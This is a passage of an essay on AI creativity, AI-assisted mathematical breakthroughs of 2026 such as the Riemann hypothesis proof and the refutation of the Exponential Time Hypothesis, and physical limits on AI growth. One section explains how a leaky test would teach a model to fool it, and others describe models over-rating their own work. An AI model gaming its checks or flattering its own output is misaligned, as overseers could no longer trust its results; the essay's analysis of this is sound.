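Much of that small share may not be real listening. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means someone uses software to play tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, people listening to AI music would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

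These figures don't show that listeners prefer human music when they hear both. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so few people come across them by chance. New AI tracks also compete with decades of famous recordings. We can learn little from the figures about the best AI music, since one excellent track would be hard to notice among 90,000 ordinary ones. The low share does show that producing a lot of music is not enough to attract listeners.

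### What "better than every human artist" could mean

People set the standards for art and apply many of them at once, whereas a chess program is better than every person if it beats them all. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) counts 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. There are at least three ways to use people's judgements to compare models with humans: blind preference, expert consensus and lasting influence.

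Blind preference is the easiest kind of comparison to make. Readers choose between two works without being told who or what wrote them, which removes prejudice for or against machines. But the result depends on the readers. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first comparison, experts clearly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers gave mixed results. Hiding the author also removes part of what people value in some works, such as memoirs.

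Even clear preferences may not produce a winner. Suppose that three readers rank three novels:

| Reader | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Caz | C | A | B |

Suppose three readers compare three novels, A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every novel loses to another, so none is the best by majority vote. If tastes in fiction are like this, many readers could think a machine writes better than anyone, and it could still fail to beat every novelist in a vote.

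Expert consensus gives more weight to people who know the field and can recognise skill that ordinary readers miss. But experts also judge by the standards of their time, as Semmelweis's colleagues did, so they may be worst at judging the work that changes a field most. Prizes can also set a low bar. Zhuo and colleagues mention that an AI-generated picture won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition in 2022, but few people would take that win as proof that a machine had overtaken the great painters.

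Lasting influence is a better measure of work that is ahead of its time, because later artists have decades to decide what was worth building on. But it can't settle the question soon, since a model from 2026 wouldn't have a fifty-year record until about 2076. Influence also depends on exposure. If AI supplies half of all new music, it could shape what people write next even if no single piece is outstanding.

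A demanding but workable test would combine these measures. Experienced readers who didn't know who wrote each book would have to prefer a machine's novels to those of each leading novelist, and readers a generation later would have to agree. Even this test would give no credit for work too subtle for any human reader, so the audience's abilities limit how far a machine could be seen to surpass human artists.

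Automatic scoring can't yet replace those readers. Tutone and colleagues compared people's ratings with seven common software measures of text and found almost no agreement. One of them, the Creativity Index, checks how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, and its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. People tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories whose sentences differed more in meaning, probably because a story also has to hold together. This casts some doubt on the film-plot results, because Zhuo and colleagues gave higher scores to summaries whose words were further apart in meaning.

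The language model that Tutone and colleagues tried as a judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and originality, and gave the human stories lower marks on all eleven qualities. Its marks for how surprising the human stories were had almost no correlation with people's marks (0.01). Other models might judge better, but this bias makes earlier results from automated marking less convincing. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) found that 24 models slightly outscored 24 students at inventing words and metaphors, by 0.52 to 0.48, but the marking tool relies partly on GPT-4 and the students were working in a second language.

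A judge like this would do little to make models more creative, because reinforcement learning only works when some attempts score higher than others. Developers can pay people to judge instead, but this is slow for long works such as novels, which take hours to read.

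## What AI has discovered, and where checking runs out

Where a computer can judge the results, as it can with a finished game of Go or a formal proof, AI systems have gone well beyond the human work they first learned from.

### How a system gets beyond its examples

The method is training by reward, repeated in a loop:

1. The system proposes many different solutions to a problem.
2. A program tests each of them.
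3. The software discards the failures and keeps whatever passes.
4. Training adjusts the network so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. The system starts again, usually on harder problems.

Human examples matter most at the start, because they make the first attempts sensible enough for a few to succeed. Further training can then turn an approach that people rarely take into the model's usual one. Suppose the model tries a promising approach only once in every 1,000 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of trying it at least once. If each round of training then doubles the odds of that approach, the model will use it about half the time after ten rounds, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024.

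The loop has nothing to learn from if no attempt ever succeeds. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, only about one attempt in a million gets the whole proof right. But if a program can check each step separately, the model can retry each one until it passes, which takes about 40 tries in all. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, provides this kind of check. A valid step may still not help complete the proof, so the model also needs some sense of which steps are worth trying.

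The test has to be very reliable. Suppose that 10 attempts out of 10,000 are correct, and that the test passes all of those but also lets through some wrong ones:

| Wrong attempts that pass | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 999 | 1% |

In the last two rows, training on whatever passed would mostly teach the model to fool the test.

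### Move 37

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in human games of Go, then improved by playing against itself. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, its 37th move was one it estimated a person would play about one time in 10,000. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move.

AlphaGo could choose such a move because it used separate networks to estimate which moves a person would make and who would win from a given position. Cropley's formula, which measures how good a choice is by how likely it is, would rate move 37 as almost worthless. People can find such moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

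In 2017 DeepMind extended the self-play method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of each game. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played chess better than the program Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have been rearranging human play.

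Games are unusually easy to learn this way because they have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. In mathematics, a proof can also be clearly judged right or wrong, but there is no equivalent of a fixed board, and nobody can be sure in advance that a given problem has a solution within reach. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks mathematics may have had its own Move 37 moment in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

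### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. Below a trillion, there are nearly 38 billion primes, and the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

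On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. In an accompanying note, Alpöge writes that he had planned since he was a student to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem.

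The proof drew partly on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. Alpöge had recognised a form of that argument in work that OpenAI's model produced in October, so even the human contribution drew partly on AI. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times the same solution repeats, and it is hard to find an equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in repeated theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested applying about √X lifts in a row when studying primes up to X, which means about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

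He says he was out of his element in the later stages, where Claude's knowledge of the relevant mathematics was better than his. The work took about six weeks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running report on mathematics and AI, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

An earlier attempt gives a rough comparison. In August, an Anthropic staff member simply asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Its first 650 or so ideas all failed. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself and proved a weaker result, raising the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the autumn attempt succeeded, but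 so may improvements in Claude or OpenAI's October results, which Claude could not have used in August.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files of the proof and running it through two independently written checkers, which found no errors. The Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend, so Rubinstein also set out the theorems exactly as they appear in the code and explained why they express the hypothesis.

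### Known ideas or new ones

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof is expected to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). So far, the announced proof looks more like a set of new connections. The main tools listed in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the proof's code, come from existing theories of symmetric functions and of the symmetries of equations. Tao's preliminary view is that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, remarked that it contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years.

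In Boden's terms, this would be combination on an enormous scale rather than transformation. But mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well enough to rule out a new concept in the code. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, still rests on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but leaves out a key estimate. Anthropic's researchers cut the code to 76,000 lines within five days, about 1/220 of its original length, which suggests that much of the original was padding rather than insight.

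Mathematicians know more about a related result from October, when OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which gives a weaker limit on the error in counting primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this proof relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł, who also developed some of those techniques, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi version. A result can therefore be very valuable even if it combines only familiar ideas.

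### Results with less human direction

The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. People chose the problems but mostly did not steer the work.

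The 9% success rate was on open research problems, which are much harder than homework, but it still means that the problems AI solved were the ones that suited it best. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of that code and confirming that it was internally consistent. Readers had to find any mistakes in the other papers themselves.

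The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence on this point because people had named it in advance as a test of AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sceptics could reasonably ask whether earlier successes were just famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. That objection is harder to make about the problem most often chosen beforehand. The problem may still have been within human reach. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a separate proof of more than 900 pages, which he says still has serious problems.

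On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point in the same space in an orderly way. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the operator never moves any point out of. For example, a rotation of ordinary three-dimensional space keeps the points on its axis where they are, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, has one.

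Claude's paper proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by building an operator on Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. Per Enflo and Charles Read used the same general strategy in the twentieth century to build such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces. Their constructions did not work in Hilbert space, so the example is new. Because the paper is so short, specialists should be able to judge its ideas much sooner than those in the Riemann proof.

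Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers on the same day, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A system's class group measures how badly this fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group appears. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026), a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. Because Pagano guided the agents, this is better evidence for what experts and AI can do together than for what AI can do alone.

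Anthropic reported in October that, without human input, an internal Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science.

The names on these papers don't reliably show who did what. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude, and DeepMind still names its researchers. AI builds on people's work even when nobody steers it. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May relied on difficult mathematics done by people, but that none of them should be credited with the solution itself.

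### What is left of the claim that models can't be original

The proofs of 2026 were new to mathematics, experts consider many of them important, and some came from a model given only one prompt. They refute, for mathematics, Cropley's claim that a language model will never produce something truly original and effective at a professional level.

Someone could defend Cropley by pointing out that these systems combine a language model with training by reward, long searches and a proof checker. His claim would then apply only to models that just continue text in the most likely way. The leading systems don't work like that, so we could infer little from it about what AI can do.

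As far as anyone can tell, AI only combined known ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. But most expert work is also exploration or combination, so this doesn't separate AI from ordinary experts. It may separate AI from the few people who create new branches of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) in July that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask. The most famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had written down long before, so they can't show whether AI could have thought of those questions.

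Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the Riemann proof isn't really a proof, because a proof has to be something that people can share and follow, and that helps them understand why a theorem is true (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). Buzzard agrees that this understanding is missing. McBurnett quotes him as saying that at the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Golden that a computer is much pickier than he is, but that he still has to work to understand the proof for himself (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

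This shows that the proof lacks something mathematicians value, but the proof is still useful. People can now rely on every theorem that assumed the hypothesis, even if they don't understand why the hypothesis is true. The objection may also be temporary, since an argument that nobody understands in its first month could be in textbooks in ten years.

Even so, De Toffoli and Duede identify work that Lean can't check. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports that many mathematicians feel proofs were always a stand-in for human understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that an explanation is illuminating. Someone has to read the explanation to see whether it helps, so part of mathematics is difficult to check for the same reason as fiction.

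### Work that no program can check

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Scores on standard tests therefore concealed a large difference in how useful the models were. Epoch reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

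An average of 82% is close to the pass mark, but grading by pass or fail can make a near miss look like a complete failure. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks and standards are one organisation's, so other employers might get different results.

The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. These weaknesses are to be expected when the propose-and-check loop has no reliable check. Making a hundred attempts helps only if something can pick out the best one, and a system that favors its own work will tend to keep its first draft.

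In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. This description fits METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations in the same month that they set records for software skills.

AI can keep improving at open-ended tasks even as the gap between them and checkable tasks grows. If scores on checkable tasks rise from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 40 to 60, the gap triples. Kapoor and his colleagues themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Williams raises the possibility of a strange future in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

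### A lasting limit or a delay

On a pessimistic reading, the gap will last because nobody can measure taste with a score. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, those methods may help much less with work that has no definite test.

The obvious substitute for a test is a learned judge, a model that predicts how people would rate a piece of work. Developers already use such judges when they train chatbots. A judge doesn't have to be perfect to help. If its scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow a bell curve, then:

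expected quality of the judge's favourite = r × expected best of all the attempts

Out of 1,000 independent attempts, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality would pick one 1.62 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge would pick one 3.24 standard deviations above average, and would need only twelve attempts to do about as well as the first judge. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the Creativity Index and people's ratings. A judge with that correlation would pick one only 0.23 standard deviations above average from the same 1,000 attempts.

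Training makes this harder, because a system that practises against a judge will find work that the judge overrates. The correlation may then fall where it matters most. In Epoch's test, some models preferred their own output to better human work, and a judge that can't recognise work better than its own can't lead a system past its current level. Neither can a judge like the model that gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity.

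The optimistic view is that taste can be scored too, but scoring it takes longer. AlphaGo had to solve a small version of this problem. Nobody can check whether a position in the middle of a game is good, but the game eventually produces a winner. DeepMind used the results of millions of games to train a network to judge any position by predicting the winner.

Many kinds of open-ended work have outcomes too. Customers keep or abandon a product, experiments succeed or fail, and other researchers build on a theory or forget it. If AI learns from such results, it should improve first in fields where they come quickly and in large numbers, such as software design, and much later in fields where they take decades, such as literature. AlphaGo could play millions of games in little time, but no literary culture can produce millions of judgments that each take fifty years to form.

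Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also favours a delay. After further training on an author's complete works, a model's writing won over expert readers, although the training used no automatic test of literary quality. A model can therefore improve a great deal at open-ended work by learning from excellent examples. Learning from examples is a less promising way to surpass them, and AlphaZero needed games with a clear winner to surpass human play.

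People are the best evidence that the lack of an automatic test is not an absolute barrier. Great novelists had no program to score their drafts. They learned from reading, a few editors and their own reactions, and their judgement was good enough to reject a first draft and recognise a better one. Someone who agrees with De Jaegher that judgement depends on having something at stake could reply that machines lack what made this possible. The claim that taste is beyond machines would then depend on the argument about stakes, not on the lack of an automatic test.

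The evidence favours a delay over a lasting limit for work that people can judge soon after it is finished, because good examples and human ratings have already improved models at it. The evidence is much less clear for work whose merit present readers can't recognise. One round of results can't settle the matter, but Epoch could help by repeating its test. If the limit is lasting, later models should stay below its staff standard however much better they become at proofs and code.

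## How far off the limits of physics and logic are

Even an AI system with perfect judgement would need energy to run and time to get results. If present physics is right, AI ability therefore cannot grow without limit. People who take enormous gains seriously accept this. Chalmers writes that finite energy would rule out endless growth even in a universe without relativity or quantum mechanics. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could speed up its own development, also treats infinite progress as implausible.

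The energy argument is that each step of an ordinary computation uses a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of steps. Memory also sets a limit, because it restricts how many different programs a computer can hold. With one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, there are at most 2^8,000,000,000 possible programs, and the best of them sets the ceiling. Adding memory raises this ceiling but never removes it. Because the number of programs has about 2.4 billion digits, the argument proves that a ceiling exists but not how high it is.

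### Forethought's estimate

Forethought tried to work out the distance in March 2025. It measured the room for growth in effective compute and divided it into three parts:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | About 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | About 14 instead of 5 | 32 |

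The software figure of five orders of magnitude comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for about thirty years. It guessed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6, once trained, did as much useful work per operation as a brain does, its training would have been 100,000 times less efficient than a person's learning.

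Another four to ten come from improving on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and the brain's methods have to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15, and Forethought used the midpoint.

The guess about GPT-6 now looks too high for leading models in general, given the figures Faisal reported for Claude. With 10²⁶ in place of 10²⁹, the same method gives 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9. This doesn't necessarily mean Forethought set the limit too high. If better software let developers use less computing power, they have already covered part of the distance to the limit.

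The estimate of four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain is even less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the same distance. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors says the method was to interview people about possible improvements, ask them to guess how large each would be, and have others review the results. The author calls the allowance for all other possible improvements "especially ungrounded".

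### Landauer's limit

The figure for chips rests on firmer physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, where T is about 300, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder computer saved.

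To turn erasures into useful work, Forethought assumes ten per operation. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. The rest is division:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ today = 3 × 10⁶

Chips could therefore become about three million times more efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. This assumes ten erasures per operation, which is a rough guess. If a real circuit needed 1,000, the possible gain would fall to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, so most of the gain would require kinds of chip that nobody has developed yet. Reversible computing could allow larger gains because its circuits avoid erasing information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply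 to them, but these circuits are still experimental.

The same figures support Chalmers's view that human thought is far from the physical limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 1/600,000 of the limit. By this rough measure, current chips are within a factor of five of the brain's efficiency.

### Energy, and how quickly growth would use it up

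Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy as it uses now. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply that by another billion.

These limits are very loose. The 3,000-fold increase would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, leaving little for farms and forests. Forethought sets such human constraints aside, and notes that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physics does. It labels the essay a rough research note and expresses less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

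Even that much room would not last long at the present rate. If effective compute kept growing 14-fold a year, the rate Suleyman's figures imply, it would rise by 23 orders of magnitude in about 20 years and by 32 in about 28. Nobody could surround the Sun with solar panels by the 2050s, so growth has to slow within a few decades. Chalmers similarly points out that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people.

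### What the extra computing power would buy

These are all amounts of computing power, not of ability. For pretraining, the scaling law gives a way to estimate the effect on prediction. With the exponent of 0.05, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) shrinks as follows:

| Increase in effective compute | Calculation | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude | 10^(−0.6) | 25% |
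| 18 | 10^(−0.9) | 13% |
| 23 | 10^(−1.15) | 7% |
| 32 | 10^(−1.6) | 2.5% |

If the law holds over this whole range, all the software progress that Forethought thinks possible would still leave a quarter of the avoidable error, and even computing with the Sun's whole energy output would not make prediction perfect. But researchers have never tested the law over such a range. An exponent of 0.04 would change the last row to 5%, and an exponent of 0.06 would change it to 1%.

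A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, so the table doesn't show that ability would rise by only a few multiples. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70, though it could be wrong. Under the same law, lowering its loss from 0.76 to that range would take between 5 and 150 times as much effective compute (at most 2.2 orders of magnitude), depending on how high the floor is and the target loss within the range.

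The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by 12 orders of magnitude since 2010. In that time AI went from struggling to recognise a cat to solving olympiad mathematics problems, even though returns were diminishing throughout. The next 12 orders of magnitude could bring less, because they would remove less error in absolute terms. Nobody has a formula that converts that reduction in error into discoveries or better novels.

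### Limits set by the task

Some limits are set by the problem, so no improvement in the system would change them. The simplest case is a solved game such as draughts. If a program already plays it perfectly, a better processor may let it move sooner but can't improve its play.

An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case. In 1936 Turing gave the best-known example, determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite of what H predicts. When D receives its own text, it stops if H predicts it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist.

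Kurt Gödel used related reasoning to prove that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are therefore more capable than any machine, because a person can see that such a statement is true. Chalmers thinks the argument fails. A person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people can always know this. Turing's result also doesn't prevent a system from settling individual cases, and a better system can settle more of them than a worse one. These theorems therefore put no ceiling near the human level.

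Chaos limits prediction. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by only about 40. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help less than this because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. A more intelligent system could get more out of the available measurements, but it could not recover details that no instrument recorded.

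Other tasks take a minimum amount of time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, so a research programme that needs ten such trials in a row takes fifty. A system that chose its trials well enough to need only two would finish in ten years, but no system, however intelligent, could finish in less than five, because it would still need at least one trial.

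AI research also has to wait for experiments, but *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made AI experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Researchers can't do the same for a medical study that has to follow patients for five years.

### A limit that turned out to be false

Turing proved that his limit exists, but other limits in computer science are conjectures. In October 2026, AI refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

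The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention at most three statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each statement meets every condition.

Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for n statements, or about 10³⁰ for 100 statements. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that lowers the base from 2 to the golden ratio, about 1.618. This cuts the number of steps for 100 statements to about 8 × 10²⁰, but the growth is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable. Under their hypothesis, researchers might keep lowering the base, but no algorithm could get it below some fixed number greater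 than 1.

Many other results depended on this hypothesis. For example, computer scientists used it to argue that the obvious way of finding a group of k mutual friends in a large network is essentially the best possible. The evidence for the hypothesis was mostly that nobody had done better. William Gasarch, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gave this long record of failure as a reason to believe the hypothesis, but noted that it "is not mathematical evidence". He wrote this two years before the refutation and published it afterwards in the blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

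OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main part of the new running time is:

2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually gets below every fixed base above 1. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 when n is a million and still about 0.36 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

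Anthropic posted its own proof the next day. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its internal model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, while producing 14 million tokens of output. People then simplified the argument. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who say the main ideas were their own but used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

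The refutation showed that a supposed limit of logic was false, but a physical limit keeps it from having any direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a puzzle needs at least 2^131,071 statements and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits, before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every combination. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

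Practical programs never depended on the hypothesis being false. They already solve many real puzzles by learning from each dead end, and Lance Fortnow, the blog's other author, expects that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them. A limit on the hardest possible cases may therefore reveal little about the cases people care about.

Two related conjectures were disproved in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, ignoring constants, that saves less than 2% of the steps. Gasarch suggests a new conjecture, that nobody will get below n^1.5, though he jokes that AI will eventually disprove that too.

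Gasarch mentions one supposed limit that held. The Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, turned out to be true. He was therefore right about one of four favourite assumptions and wrong about three. He chose which cases to write about, so the ratio is little evidence about conjectures in general. But the cases do show that "nobody has done better" is weak support for a ceiling, even when experts have tried for decades.

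### What is still open

Nobody has settled the larger question of P versus NP, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer could quickly check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but no known method finds such a group much faster than trying them all. Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, describes the question as whether trying possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method.

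The October result does not change this. It offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many statements. It would take a far stronger result to find comparably fast algorithms for every problem of this type.

Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, but that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every fast algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he compares setting language models to work on it with asking a crowd of cavemen to reach the Moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. The reader added that people could once have called Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement,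 yet mathematicians eventually proved it.

Fortnow's record lends some support to the reader's objection. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls thinking in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but in less than five years it was finding proofs itself.

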